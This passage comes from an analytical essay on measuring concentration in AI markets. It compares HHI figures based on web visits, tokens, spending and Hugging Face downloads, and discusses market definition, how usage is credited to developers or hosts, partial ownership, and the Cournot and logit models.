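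Some figures that look like usage shares measure something else. The analytics firm Statcounter put ChatGPT at 51.6% in October, Gemini at 28.9%, Perplexity at 15.0% and Claude at 2.3%. Momentic thinks these figures track how often assistants send people to other websites, which would explain Perplexity's high share, since it often cites sources. The HHI of Statcounter's shares is about 3,725, close to the 3,968 for web visits in the same month, even though Perplexity had only 0.8% of the visits. Comparing only the indices would hide this difference. A month earlier, Statcounter put ChatGPT at 80.5%, which alone contributes almost 6,500 points to the HHI.

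### Tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway

Much business use of AI involves no visit, because a company's software sends requests straight to a model. Tokens measure this use better, but they also weight long tasks heavily, such as an agent reading through a large body of code. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, requests to it used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to its predecessor, K2.5. A developer's share of tokens can therefore rise without more customers or more requests.

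*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) gives shares of tokens and spending for July on Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests from applications to models from many developers. Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens and 65.1% of the spending. Four developers of open-weight models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) together had 36% of the tokens and 8.6% of the spending.

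On the same platform in the same month, spending is more than twice as concentrated as tokens. The HHI is between about 1,790 and 2,020 by tokens and between about 4,430 and 4,860 by spending. DeepSeek had about a quarter of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8% and Google, in fourth place, 10.7%, so no developer in the remaining 21.7% can have a larger share than Google. For spending, Vercel reports a combined 89% for the four largest frontier developers, and most of the uncertainty comes from how the three other than Anthropic divide their 23.9%.

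Anthropic's share of spending is larger than its share of tokens because its tokens cost more. Dividing the first share by the second shows that they cost about 2.2 times the gateway's average. Vercel gives a figure of 4.4 times in its summary because it compares Anthropic with all other developers, not with an average that includes Anthropic. The others had 34.9% of the spending and 70.2% of the tokens, so their tokens cost about half the average, and 2.2 divided by 0.5 is 4.4.

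Vercel calculates spending from each developer's published list prices, not from what customers paid, so that it can compare customers who use their own accounts with developers to other customers. Its spending share is therefore a token share weighted by list prices. If every developer gave the same percentage discount, the shares wouldn't change, but if Anthropic gave its large customers bigger discounts than its rivals did, its share of actual spending would be lower than 65.1%.

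The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows OpenAI's share of tokens falling from 12.5% to 10.3% in June, while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Customers sent OpenAI less but more expensive work. In July, 85% of the tokens OpenAI added went to its cheap GPT-5-Nano model, and the average cost of an OpenAI token dropped to 58% of its June level.

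Business uses accounted for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending in June, while consumer uses accounted for 43% of tokens and 26% of spending. Basing the index on spending instead of tokens therefore gives business customers more weight, and it also changes which suppliers dominate. Google ran 57% of the tokens for personal assistants in June but less than 2% of the tokens for coding agents. In July, DeepSeek ran nearly a third of the tokens for coding, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

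Spending leaves out people who use AI for free. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, compares seven assistants using phone app store data up to December 2025. Gemini had about 25 times as many users as Claude, but Claude had 61% more mobile revenue. If these were the only two assistants, the HHI would be about 9,260 by users, with Gemini far ahead, and about 5,270 by revenue, with Claude ahead. But app revenue is a poor measure of what Gemini is worth to Google. As the firm notes, some companies use an assistant to keep people within a wider set of products and make their money elsewhere.

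### Surveys and bills from businesses

Another approach is to count the businesses that use or pay for each supplier. According to Willison in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, for example, the corporate spending platform Ramp estimates which models companies adopt from the bills of 70,000 of its customers. An adoption rate counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as a firm that spends millions.

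Adoption figures give very little weight to the customers who bring in most of the money, because business spending on AI is extremely uneven. Fortune (2026) reported in September, using Ramp's data, that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In a hypothetical market more extreme than real ones, one company out of 100 buys only from X and accounts for 80% of all spending, while the other 99 buy only from Y. Y has 99% of this market when measured by adoption, which gives an HHI of 9,802, but X has 80% when measured by spending, which gives an HHI of 6,800.

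Adoption rates also add up to more than 100% when companies buy from several suppliers. An analyst has to rescale them to compute an HHI, and the rescaled rates still count those companies more than once, as in the example with X and Y.

Bills are more reliable than managers' memories, but Ramp's cover only its own customers. They also may not show whose model a company used if it paid through a cloud provider, as Baseten's customers on Microsoft's cloud do. Nor do they include staff's use of free chatbots at work.

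Surveys can ask about this hidden use, but their results depend much more on which companies answer than on random error. If 100 randomly chosen firms each name one main supplier, the HHI of their answers is too high on average by (1 − HHI)/100, with HHI as a fraction. For a true HHI of 2,500, that is only 75 points. A sample made up mostly of software companies could be wrong by far more, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias.

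Some publishers of usage data have a financial interest in what the data show. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that publishes survey-based estimates of what companies spend on AI models, is an investor in Anthropic. Its estimates may still be accurate, but the investment is a reason to check how the firm chose its respondents and worded its questions before computing an index from the results. Vercel sells a service for switching between models, so evidence that businesses need several of them helps its sales.

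### How much use outsiders can see

Routers such as Vercel's gateway and OpenRouter publish unusually detailed data, but only a small part of AI use passes through them. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $140 million in July 2026. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% to 5.5% on top of model costs, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. If all its revenue came from that fee, customers would be spending about $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year through it.

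Anthropic's annualized revenue in July was $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes. Even if all spending through OpenRouter had gone to these two companies, it would have been less than 3% of their combined revenue. The comparison is rough because their revenue includes chatbot subscriptions, which no router handles. Vercel's gateway also covers a small share of tokens, handling tens of trillions a month, while the hosting company Fireworks alone processes more than 30 trillion a day.

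Customers choose whether to use a router, so router data are not a random sample, and this is a bigger problem than the sample's small size. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter's typical customer as a developer looking for the cheapest useful model from a large selection. Vercel attracts teams that already build their applications on its platform, and the gateway company Kong attracts large firms that want to control AI traffic inside their own systems. Akimitsu's HHI for OpenRouter in July was about 1,150, while Vercel's for the same month was at least 1,790 by tokens.

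A company that buys all its AI from one developer has little reason to use any router. Router data therefore overrepresent customers who like to switch, and probably make the supply of AI to businesses look less concentrated than it is.

Use of AI built into other products is even harder to count. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, appear in 62% of US searches, iXBT reported, but they don't count as visits to Gemini. Momentic leaves out Meta AI because people use it inside Meta's other apps and it has no separate website to track. It also leaves out major Chinese assistants such as Doubao, which had more monthly iPhone users worldwide than Gemini between January and May, according to Business Standard. If the missing assistants had a tenth of all visits, the HHI for October would fall from 3,968 to between about 3,210 and 3,310.

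Nor do any of these shares include developers' internal use of their own models, for research and for writing software.

### The 2026 figures side by side

The table lists HHIs for 2026 from the largest available sets of shares. A range means the source doesn't give every supplier's share. The rows come from different months and different groups of users, so they don't show a trend.

| What the source counts | Period | Largest shares (%) | HHI | Effective number of firms | Source |
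|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of websites and apps | May | 46.4, 27.7, 10.3 | 3,064–3,067 | 3.3 | Business Standard |
| Unique web visitors | September | 47.8, 30.4, 11.6 | 3,375 | 3.0 | Momentic |
| App market share | January | 45.3, 25.2, 15.2 | 2,918–3,123 | 3.2–3.4 | Fortune |
| Prompts | June | 50, 30, 11 | 3,521–3,602 | 2.8 | Comscore |
| Web visits | February | 61.7, 24.4, 3.4 | about 4,440 | 2.3 | The Decoder |
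| Web visits | October | 56.6, 24.7, 11.7 | 3,968 | 2.5 | Momentic |
| Web visits, United States | October | 62.9, 16.5, 14.8 | 4,458 | 2.2 | Momentic |
| Web visits plus app sessions | July–September | 81.4, 6.8, 5.0 | 6,718 | 1.5 | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | July | 29.8, about 25, 12.8 | 1,790–2,020 | 5.0–5.6 | Vercel |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, at list prices | July | 65.1 (others not given) | 4,430–4,860 | 2.1–2.3 | Vercel |

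Suppliers missing from a source's list create at most about 430 points of uncertainty in any row, while the rows differ by almost 5,000 points. Better data on small suppliers would therefore do little to settle how concentrated AI use is. Part of the gap comes from comparing consumer assistants with a gateway for businesses, but the unit of measurement makes a large difference even within each group. ChatGPT leads in every row except Vercel's two, where Anthropic leads.

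The right unit depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many people would see a harmful change to one assistant needs the number of people who use it. Converting that number into a share, with all assistants adding up to 100%, makes it less informative. Time spent is better for judging how much people rely on one assistant when they use several, and visits are a rough substitute when nobody has measured time.

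Token counts are useful for measuring how much work models do. They are less reliable for estimating how much computing power each supplier needs, because a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. To find out which developers earn the money to pay for their next models, an analyst needs actual revenue, including subscriptions and after discounts. List-price spending on one gateway is a weak substitute. Adoption rates show how many businesses a supplier's failure could affect. Neither adoption nor spending shows how badly the failure would hurt a business, because even one with a high bill may be able to switch easily.

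## Who counts as a competitor and who is credited with the usage

Before computing an HHI from usage shares, an analyst has to decide which products to include in the total and which firm to credit with each unit of use. The second choice isn't obvious when one firm trained the model, another runs it and a third sells the product built on it. Either choice can change the HHI by 1,000 points or more, while suppliers missing from the 2026 usage data could change it by about 430 at most.

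### Drawing a market's boundary

Competition authorities decide which products belong in the same market by asking what customers would do if one of them got worse. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) defines a product market as all the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given the products' characteristics, prices and intended use. In the usual thought experiment, the analyst imagines that one firm controls a small group of products and asks whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, normally of 5% to 10%. If too many customers would leave for the rise to be profitable, the analyst adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test.

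For example, suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month and serving each customer costs $8. Raising the price to $21 increases the profit per customer from $12 to $13, so the increase is profitable only if fewer than 1 in 13 customers (7.7%) leave. If 10% would leave, most of them for one similar rival, the assistant is not a market by itself. If one firm owned both assistants and raised both prices, it would keep customers who switched between them. If only 4% would give up both, the increase is profitable and the two assistants form a market, however many other AI products exist.

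The Commission counts only substitutes that customers could switch to easily and soon. It leaves potential competitors out of the market and considers them at a later stage, so a developer that does not release its best model gets no share for that model.

Authorities differ in how much they rely on this test. HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024) explains that the Commission uses it mainly to interpret other evidence and has no obligation to apply it. In the United States, Shapiro warned in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* (2024) that the 2023 guidelines had demoted the test and that this might weaken enforcement against mergers between competitors.

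The price-increase test is hard to apply to free products because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. For these products, the European Commission asks whether customers would leave after a small but lasting drop in quality. In its Google Android case, it asked whether phone makers, users and app developers would abandon Android's app stores if those stores got slightly worse. The EU's General Court accepted this reasoning in 2022 and held that the Commission did not have to put a precise number on the drop. The Commission also does not usually calculate whether the drop would be profitable.

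One way to decide which free chatbots compete is to test whether users switch when one of them gets worse. A developer can lower a chatbot's quality by allowing fewer messages, adding advertisements or quietly answering with a smaller model. Users will notice the first two changes but may miss the third. If they stay because they haven't noticed, the test wrongly suggests that they have nowhere else to go. An outside analyst would need performance data to spot the change, so usage data alone may not even be enough to identify the competitors.

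Relying on today's prices can also put the market's boundary in the wrong place. A firm with market power has already raised its price to the point where customers start considering poor substitutes, which makes the market seem wider than it is. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about wrapping materials. The opposite error could occur in AI if developers sell below cost to win customers. A 10% price rise may then look profitable even where competition is fierce, which would make the market seem narrower than it is.

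### Three doubtful boundaries

A chatbot and a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model, may run on the same model, but few customers could replace one with the other. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday won't start writing programs to use the API if the subscription price rises by a dollar, and a bank whose software sorts a million letters a day can't paste them into a chat window. Programmers are an exception, since many coding tools work with either a subscription or an API account. AI developers can switch more easily than customers, because a firm that already sells an API could launch a chatbot within weeks. But the Commission counts such a switch only if it is as effective and immediate as switching by customers, and a new chatbot would still have to find users.

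This suggests separate indices for chatbots and APIs, with coding tools as an overlap, which also avoids adding monthly users to tokens.

The boundary between downloaded and hosted models is less clear, and Thomas treats it as a separate question of market definition. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* explains that some researchers need a model they can download because they want to retrain it on new data or examine its internal parameters. Others prefer closed models because these tend to be the most advanced, are convenient to use and don't require researchers to have their own computing equipment. A 5% price rise would lead few people in either group to switch. The test depends on customers in between, such as a company that could either run an open-weight model on a rented server or pay a host to run it. For that company, the price of a downloaded model is the cost of running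 it, even though the download is free.

Closed models and cheap open ones are the hardest to classify as competitors, because they can do much of the same work, yet customers often ignore the saving. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue combined OpenRouter usage data with benchmark scores and found, according to MIT Sloan, that open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release. Customers using a closed model when a better open one was available could have cut their costs by more than 70%, yet closed models had about 80% of usage. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* concluded that open models would have a far larger share if organisations considered only price and benchmark scores.

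If a 70% saving doesn't persuade these customers to switch, a 5% price rise probably won't. But the test depends on how many customers are close to switching, not on the average customer, and that number can change. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on June 24, 2026 to a record 62% on August 22. Some customers may have moved work from closed models to open ones. Others may have given open models work they would never have paid a closed model to do, which would raise the share without any substitution.

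The HHI depends heavily on which developers count as competitors. When every developer is included in one market, the HHI of tokens on Vercel's gateway in July was between about 1,790 and 2,020. Leaving out the four developers of open-weight models, which together had 36% of the tokens, raises Anthropic's share from 29.8% to 46.6% and the HHI to between about 2,850 and 3,130.

When two groups have no firms in common, the HHI of the combined market is

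combined HHI = w² × HHI₁ + (1 − w)² × HHI₂

where w is the first group's fraction of all usage. If two groups are the same size and each has an HHI of 4,000, treating them as one market gives 2,000. An analyst can therefore halve measured concentration without any change in what customers use.

The Commission leaves the market's boundary open when its conclusion would be the same under every plausible definition. Analysts of AI usage could similarly compute the HHI for each plausible market and publish the range. These markets should cover different geographic areas, since Momentic's web-visit data for October give an HHI of 4,458 for the United States and 3,968 for the world.

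### One set of usage credited three ways

Suppose six firms each sell one AI application, and these applications account for all usage in a market. Alpha and Beta develop closed models, and Kappa has released an open-weight model.

| Application | Usage (%) | Developer of the model | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's own assistant | 40 | Alpha | Alpha |
| Independent assistant | 20 | Alpha | Large cloud firm |
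| Coding tool | 15 | Kappa | Large cloud firm |
| Beta's own assistant | 10 | Beta | Large cloud firm |
| Search tool | 10 | Kappa | Small host |
| Writing tool | 5 | Kappa | Another small host |

Crediting the usage to the application sellers gives an HHI of 2,450, equivalent to about four equal firms. Crediting it to the hosts gives the large cloud firm 45%, Alpha 40% and the small hosts 10% and 5%, for an HHI of 3,750. Crediting it to the developers gives Alpha 60%, Kappa 30% and Beta 10%, for an HHI of 4,600.

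Crediting usage to developers combines shares as a merger would. Combining Alpha's assistant with the independent one adds 2 × 40 × 20, or 1,600 points, to the HHI. Combining the three applications that use Kappa's model adds another 550. The HHI can also be lower for developers than for applications. If one application had the whole market and sent 60%, 30% and 10% of its requests to three developers, the HHI would be 10,000 for applications and 4,600 for developers.

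Alpha and Kappa both gain share under the developer rule, but they don't have the same control over supply. Alpha can raise the price it charges the independent assistant or stop serving it. Kappa can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, and it may earn nothing from the 30% of usage credited to it. To measure control over supply, it makes more sense to credit closed models to their developers and open-weight models to their hosts. That gives Alpha 60%, the cloud firm 15%, Beta and the first small host 10% each, and the other small host 5%, for an HHI of 4,050. To measure how far a flaw in one model could spread, Kappa should keep its 30%, because all three tools that use its model would have the flaw.

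Adapted models make credit even harder to assign. If the base model accounted for only a quarter of the computing behind the coding tool in the example, as with Cursor's Composer 2, Kappa might deserve credit for only a quarter of the tool's 15%, and the developer HHI would fall to about 4,180. But computing is a questionable basis for dividing the credit, since the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much more useful it makes a model.

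### Two billion downloads

Shayne Longpre and colleagues had to make all these choices for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a November 2025 preprint on downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They used the site's weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left about 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads.

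The researchers count at most one download per user, per model, per day, so that a program fetching the same file every few minutes isn't counted as many users. They also count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, which excludes most automatic downloads of old models. For example, the program vLLM's tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

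For some analyses, the study credits adapted models to the base model's developer. The rule, given in a revised version of the study, traces each downloaded model back through its parents to one with no known parent, and credits that model's developer and country. If a model has several parents, the rule follows the first one listed. If the records list no parent for the downloaded model, the firm or person who uploaded it keeps the credit.

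Human annotators recorded the parents of the 200 most downloaded models in each week. This sample contains 2,875 models and accounts for 49.6% of downloads. According to the researchers' list of data sources, the family tree covers only this sample. For the other half of downloads, many adapters are therefore probably credited with downloads that should count toward the base model's developer. This would make downloads look less concentrated among developers than they are.

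#### A fall after 2022 and a rise in 2025

Longpre and colleagues computed the HHI and the Gini coefficient for models, developers and countries. At all three levels, concentration fell after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025.

In the early period, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. The study reports that the HHIs for countries and developers began at "around 0.3 and 0.6" respectively in 2021, but the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. The United States alone had over 60% of downloads, which contributes at least 0.36 to the country index. If the three largest developers had at most 60% between them, the developer index could not reach 0.6.

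The decline began after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images. Thousands of people published their own adaptations of it, and the download share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%. The HHI and the share of the top ten fell sharply, especially in early 2024. In 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (part of Alibaba) drove concentration up again. Together they accounted for 14% of downloads in the latest year.

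The direction of these changes is more certain than their size, because the researchers plot the later values on charts but don't list them. In their revised version, they also repeat the analysis with a six-month window, which shows the same fall and rise more sharply. Without a window, the old models are counted again. Of the two indices, the HHI is better evidence of the decline, because newcomers with few downloads can raise the Gini coefficient.

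The study probably doesn't describe a single market. No one would switch from a text classifier to an image generator because the classifier became slightly worse. Before 2023, about 75% of downloads in the annotated sample were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search. Image generators had almost none of the downloads then and 28% in 2023. In 2025, models that write text had only 20%. Part of the fall in concentration therefore came from adding a new kind of product to the total, as in the formula for combining two groups. It would have happened even if competition among text models had stayed the same.

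#### How much the crediting rule matters

The study's ranking of developers for August 2024 to August 2025 credits downloads to whoever uploaded the model. lmstudio-community ranks first with 16.4% of downloads, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%, comfy with 5.4% and Qwen with 4.6%. But lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community (2.6%) mainly repackage other developers' models to make them easier to run. Together, these three had 24.4% of downloads.

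The top ten's shares put the HHI between about 460 and 570, which is what roughly 20 equal uploaders would produce. The HHI could be as high as about 1,320 if the intermediaries' downloads all belonged to DeepSeek's models, or as low as about 160 if they belonged to a great many small developers. Neither extreme is realistic, but the choice of how to credit three repackagers' downloads can change the index by a factor of eight. DeepSeek and Qwen's 14% also probably understates how widely people use their models, because it leaves out repackaged copies.

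Assigning downloads to countries poses a similar problem. In the same year, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%, but unaffiliated users had 33.8% and international or online groups 23.8%. The researchers did not assign individual users to countries, to protect their privacy. Treating unaffiliated users and international or online groups as two countries gives an HHI of about 2,280, while leaving them out gives about 3,160. China's lead over the United States is also small compared with the 57.6% of downloads not assigned to a country. According to the revised version, its national figures reflect where organisations have their headquarters, not where all the work took place.

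#### What a download leaves out

A download shows that someone fetched a model but not what they did with it. A person who deletes the file the same day counts as one download, and so does a company that copies it to a thousand servers and answers millions of requests. The revised version says that downloads do not directly measure deployment, requests or revenue, and that the records exclude models that their owners later deleted or made private.

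Closed models are missing from the study because no one can download them. OpenAI's share comes from open models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, so the decline in that share on Hugging Face is not evidence that ChatGPT lost users.

The two versions of the study report the same number of models, the same number of downloads and the same winners and losers, but they describe the result differently. The abstract of the November 2025 preprint reports a "fundamental rebalancing of economic power" and a possible "new consolidation of market power" led by DeepSeek and Qwen. The abstract of the revised version, now under review at a journal, reports a rebalancing of "usage share" and a possible consolidation in "download-based usage".

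The new wording is more accurate. A developer with economic power could charge more, impose conditions or cut people off, and the study has no data on any of these. A developer that gives its weights away under a permissive licence has little of this power over people who have already downloaded them, even if it has a large share of downloads.

### Another count from the same website

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, also used downloads from Hugging Face but found a very different picture of concentration. They tracked about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023 to March 2026, leaving out image generators and models that only classify or encode text. They didn't exclude older models, and they counted every request for a model's files as a download, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted one per user per day.

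By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads out of about 2.04 billion, or 46%, and Meta's Llama models had 476 million, or 23%. These two developers alone put the HHI at 2,680 or more, about five times the figure for uploaders in Longpre and colleagues' ranking. The periods differ, but much of the gap arises because Lambert and Brand leave out the image models and most of the small uploaders and repackagers that make Hugging Face look fragmented.

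Both studies found that China had overtaken the United States, though by different measures. Longpre and colleagues put China ahead for the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand add up all downloads since November 2023 and find that China moved ahead in late July 2025. Its lead in their totals then grew from 23 million downloads in August to 428 million in March. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because their figures exclude unusual spikes in downloads up to July 2025 but not from August onwards. A burst of automated requests would therefore count only in the later period.

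Download counts are also skewed towards small models, which are cheap to run and often loaded by software developers for automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the open models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

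To compare large and small models more fairly, Lambert and Brand propose a relative adoption metric. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, meaning it had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth model in its size class. These scores can't be used to calculate an HHI because they are ratios to a benchmark rather than shares of a total.

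Lambert and Brand argue that the other usage data they examined correlate strongly with downloads, but this holds only for regions, not for individual developers. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the tokens for leading open models also rose, from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. But DeepSeek had the largest share of tokens in January 2026, at 31.1%, although its models had far fewer downloads than Qwen's. Xiaomi had 27.2%, almost all from a model that was released the previous month and had very few downloads. Meta had fallen out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025 but still ranked second in total downloads seven months later.

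Downloads are reasonable evidence of which open models people try, adapt and build into software, but poor evidence of which models are used most. An index based on downloads is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated usage is.

### When rivals own parts of each other

An HHI treats every firm on the list as independent, which is often untrue in AI. Google competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, and Microsoft sells its own assistant while owning part of OpenAI. A firm that owns part of a rival has less reason to take customers from it, because some of the rival's lost profit would have been its own.

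Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI in 1986 to account for such links in joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended it to partial ownership in 2000. It adds a term for each pair of linked firms:

modified HHI = HHI + Σ λⱼₖ × sⱼ × sₖ

The sum covers every ordered pair of different firms, so each link can count in both directions. The two firms' shares are sⱼ and sₖ, and λⱼₖ is the value that firm j's managers place on a dollar of firm k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's. If the firms are independent, λ is 0 and the index is the ordinary HHI. If they have merged, λ is 1 in both directions, which adds 2sⱼsₖ, the same increase as in an ordinary merger.

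O'Brien and Salop calculate λ from who owns and who controls each firm:

λⱼₖ = (Σ γᵢⱼ × βᵢₖ) / (Σ γᵢⱼ × βᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over the owners i of firm j, where β is an owner's right to a firm's profits and γ is the owner's influence over its decisions. These are separate terms because an investor can have a large financial stake in a firm and no say in how it is run.

Suppose that in the earlier market, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the 30% supplier buys a fifth of the 10% supplier.

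| Link between the 30% and 10% suppliers | Points added | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,600 |
| A 20% stake with no control | 60 | 4,660 |
| A full merger | 600 | 5,200 |
| A 20% stake with complete control | 1,560 | 6,160 |

If the investor has no control, only its own behaviour changes. It values a dollar of the smaller firm's profit at 20 cents, which adds 0.2 × 30 × 10, or 60 points. If it has complete control, it also runs the smaller firm in its own interest. The investor keeps every dollar it earns as the 30% supplier but only 20 cents of each dollar the 10% supplier earns, so it would sacrifice a dollar of the smaller firm's profit to gain 21 cents for itself. The smaller firm then values its rival's profit at five times its own, which adds another 5 × 30 × 10, or 1,500 points. Partial ownership with control can therefore be worse for competition than a merger. Complete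 control with a 20% stake is an extreme case, because other shareholders would normally object.

Adjusting the HHI for stakes without control usually changes it little. In Sensor Tower's figures for May 2026, Gemini had 27.7% of users and Claude 10.3%. If Google owned a quarter of Anthropic and had no influence over it, the HHI would rise by about 71 points, from 3,064 to 3,135. Disagreement over who controls a developer therefore affects the HHI much more than the exact size of a stake does.

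The modified HHI formula comes from a model in which firms sell the same product at one price and compete by choosing how much to produce. In that model, the average profit margin, weighted by share, equals the HHI (as a fraction) divided by how sensitive buyers are to price. When firms are linked, the modified HHI replaces the ordinary HHI. Free assistants of varying quality don't fit this model well, so the modified HHI of user shares is more useful for comparing ownership arrangements than for predicting prices.

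The formula also counts only ownership and leaves out hosting revenue. Amazon hosts Claude and would earn money from its use even if Amazon held no shares in Anthropic. A cloud firm that both hosts a rival's model and owns part of the rival has two reasons not to compete too hard.

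## The assumption that competitors are comparable

Using an HHI to measure competition assumes that the firms are comparable. An HHI of token shares counts a token from a small, cheap AI model the same as a token from the best one on sale. It is also the same whether two suppliers with 20% each compete for the same customers or serve entirely different ones. The usual argument for using the index to measure competition comes from a theory that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. The modified HHI, which accounts for firms owning parts of each other, is based on the same theory.

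### From market shares to profit margins

In Cournot's theory, all firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. The price settles at the level where customers buy everything the firms produce. Syverson (2019) derives the HHI from these assumptions in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*.

Firm i produces qᵢ units, all firms together produce Q, and the price P falls as Q rises. The firm's profit is

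profit = qᵢ × P − C(qᵢ)

where C is its total cost. One more unit earns the firm the price minus the cost of making that unit, cᵢ. But the extra unit also pushes the market price down slightly, and the firm loses that much on everything it sells. Profit is highest when the gain and the loss are equal:

P − cᵢ = qᵢ × (fall in price per extra unit)

Dividing both sides by P, and multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by Q, gives

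(P − cᵢ)/P = (qᵢ/Q) × (fall in price per extra unit × Q/P)

The left-hand side is the firm's profit margin as a fraction of its price, which economists call the Lerner index. On the right, qᵢ/Q is the firm's market share, sᵢ. The last bracket is 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. So

margin of firm i = sᵢ/ε

Weighting each firm's margin by its share and adding them up gives

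average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)/ε = HHI/ε

In this result, the HHI squares each firm's share because the share counts once as the firm's weight in the average margin and once through the firm's own margin. If suppliers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% face an elasticity of 2, their margins are 30%, 15% and 5%. The share-weighted average is 23%, which is the HHI of 0.46 divided by the elasticity.

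At a price of $10 per million tokens, those margins mean the suppliers' costs are $7, $8.50 and $9.50. In this theory, one firm can be larger than another only because it makes the same product more cheaply. Performance data would add nothing, because the products would all perform the same.

The result depends on the premises that the products are identical, they sell at one price, firms choose quantities and let the price adjust, and each firm maximizes its current profit instead of sacrificing some of it to win customers for later.

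### When products differ

Economists who study products that are not identical often use a formula called logit demand. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, use it alongside Cournot's theory. Each customer picks the option that is worth most to them after subtracting its price, and part of that worth is a matter of personal taste. Product j's share is then

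sⱼ = exp((bⱼ − pⱼ)/λ) / A

where bⱼ is its quality in dollars, pⱼ is its price, and λ measures how much tastes vary. A is the sum of the same expression over all the options, including buying nothing.

If a firm with one product raises its price by a small amount, its share falls at a rate of sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)/λ. The firm earns more from each customer who stays and loses its markup on each one who leaves. These balance when

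pⱼ − cⱼ = λ/(1 − sⱼ)

so the markup rises with the firm's own share, as in Cournot's theory. But it never falls below λ. If a thousand firms each had a tenth of a percent of the market, Cournot's theory would put their margins close to zero, while logit would still give each a markup of about λ. As Syverson points out, a market can be very unconcentrated and still have a lot of market power in it.

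Logit also determines where departing customers go. Economists describe this with the diversion ratio, which is the fraction of a product's departing customers who switch to a given rival. Under logit, the diversion ratio from product j to product k is

diversion ratio = sₖ/(1 − sⱼ)

so the customers spread over the rivals in proportion to the rivals' shares. The table applies both theories to the same three suppliers, assuming that everyone buys from one of them.

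| Usage share | Cournot margin (ε = 2) | Logit markup (λ = $1) | Fraction of the leader's departing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | $2.50 | – |
| 30% | 15% | $1.43 | 75% |
| 10% | 5% | $1.11 | 25% |

Published usage shares leave out people who use no AI, although the logit model's market includes them. If half of the potential customers bought nothing, the leader's 60% of usage would be 30% of the potential market, and its markup would be $1.43 instead of $2.50.

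*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies a logit model to competition among AI developers. A developer's share rises with the capability of its models and falls with its price, and differences in customers' tastes keep the best developer from taking the whole market.

Logit therefore drops the assumption that products are identical but keeps a weaker one, that no two products are more alike than any other two. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, distinguishes between vertical differentiation, where everyone agrees which product is better, and horizontal differentiation, where some customers prefer one product and some the other at the same price. Logit allows for both, but it treats each customer's taste for one product as unrelated to their taste for the next. Under logit, a programmer who loves one Claude model is no more likely than anyone else to love its successor.

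### The same score at a tenth of the price

The most detailed evidence on whether AI meets these conditions comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and daily token counts for hundreds of AI models from OpenRouter's website and matched them with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. The index covered about half of the models but 87% of the tokens. To study individual firms, they used Microsoft's records of business customers on its Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025.

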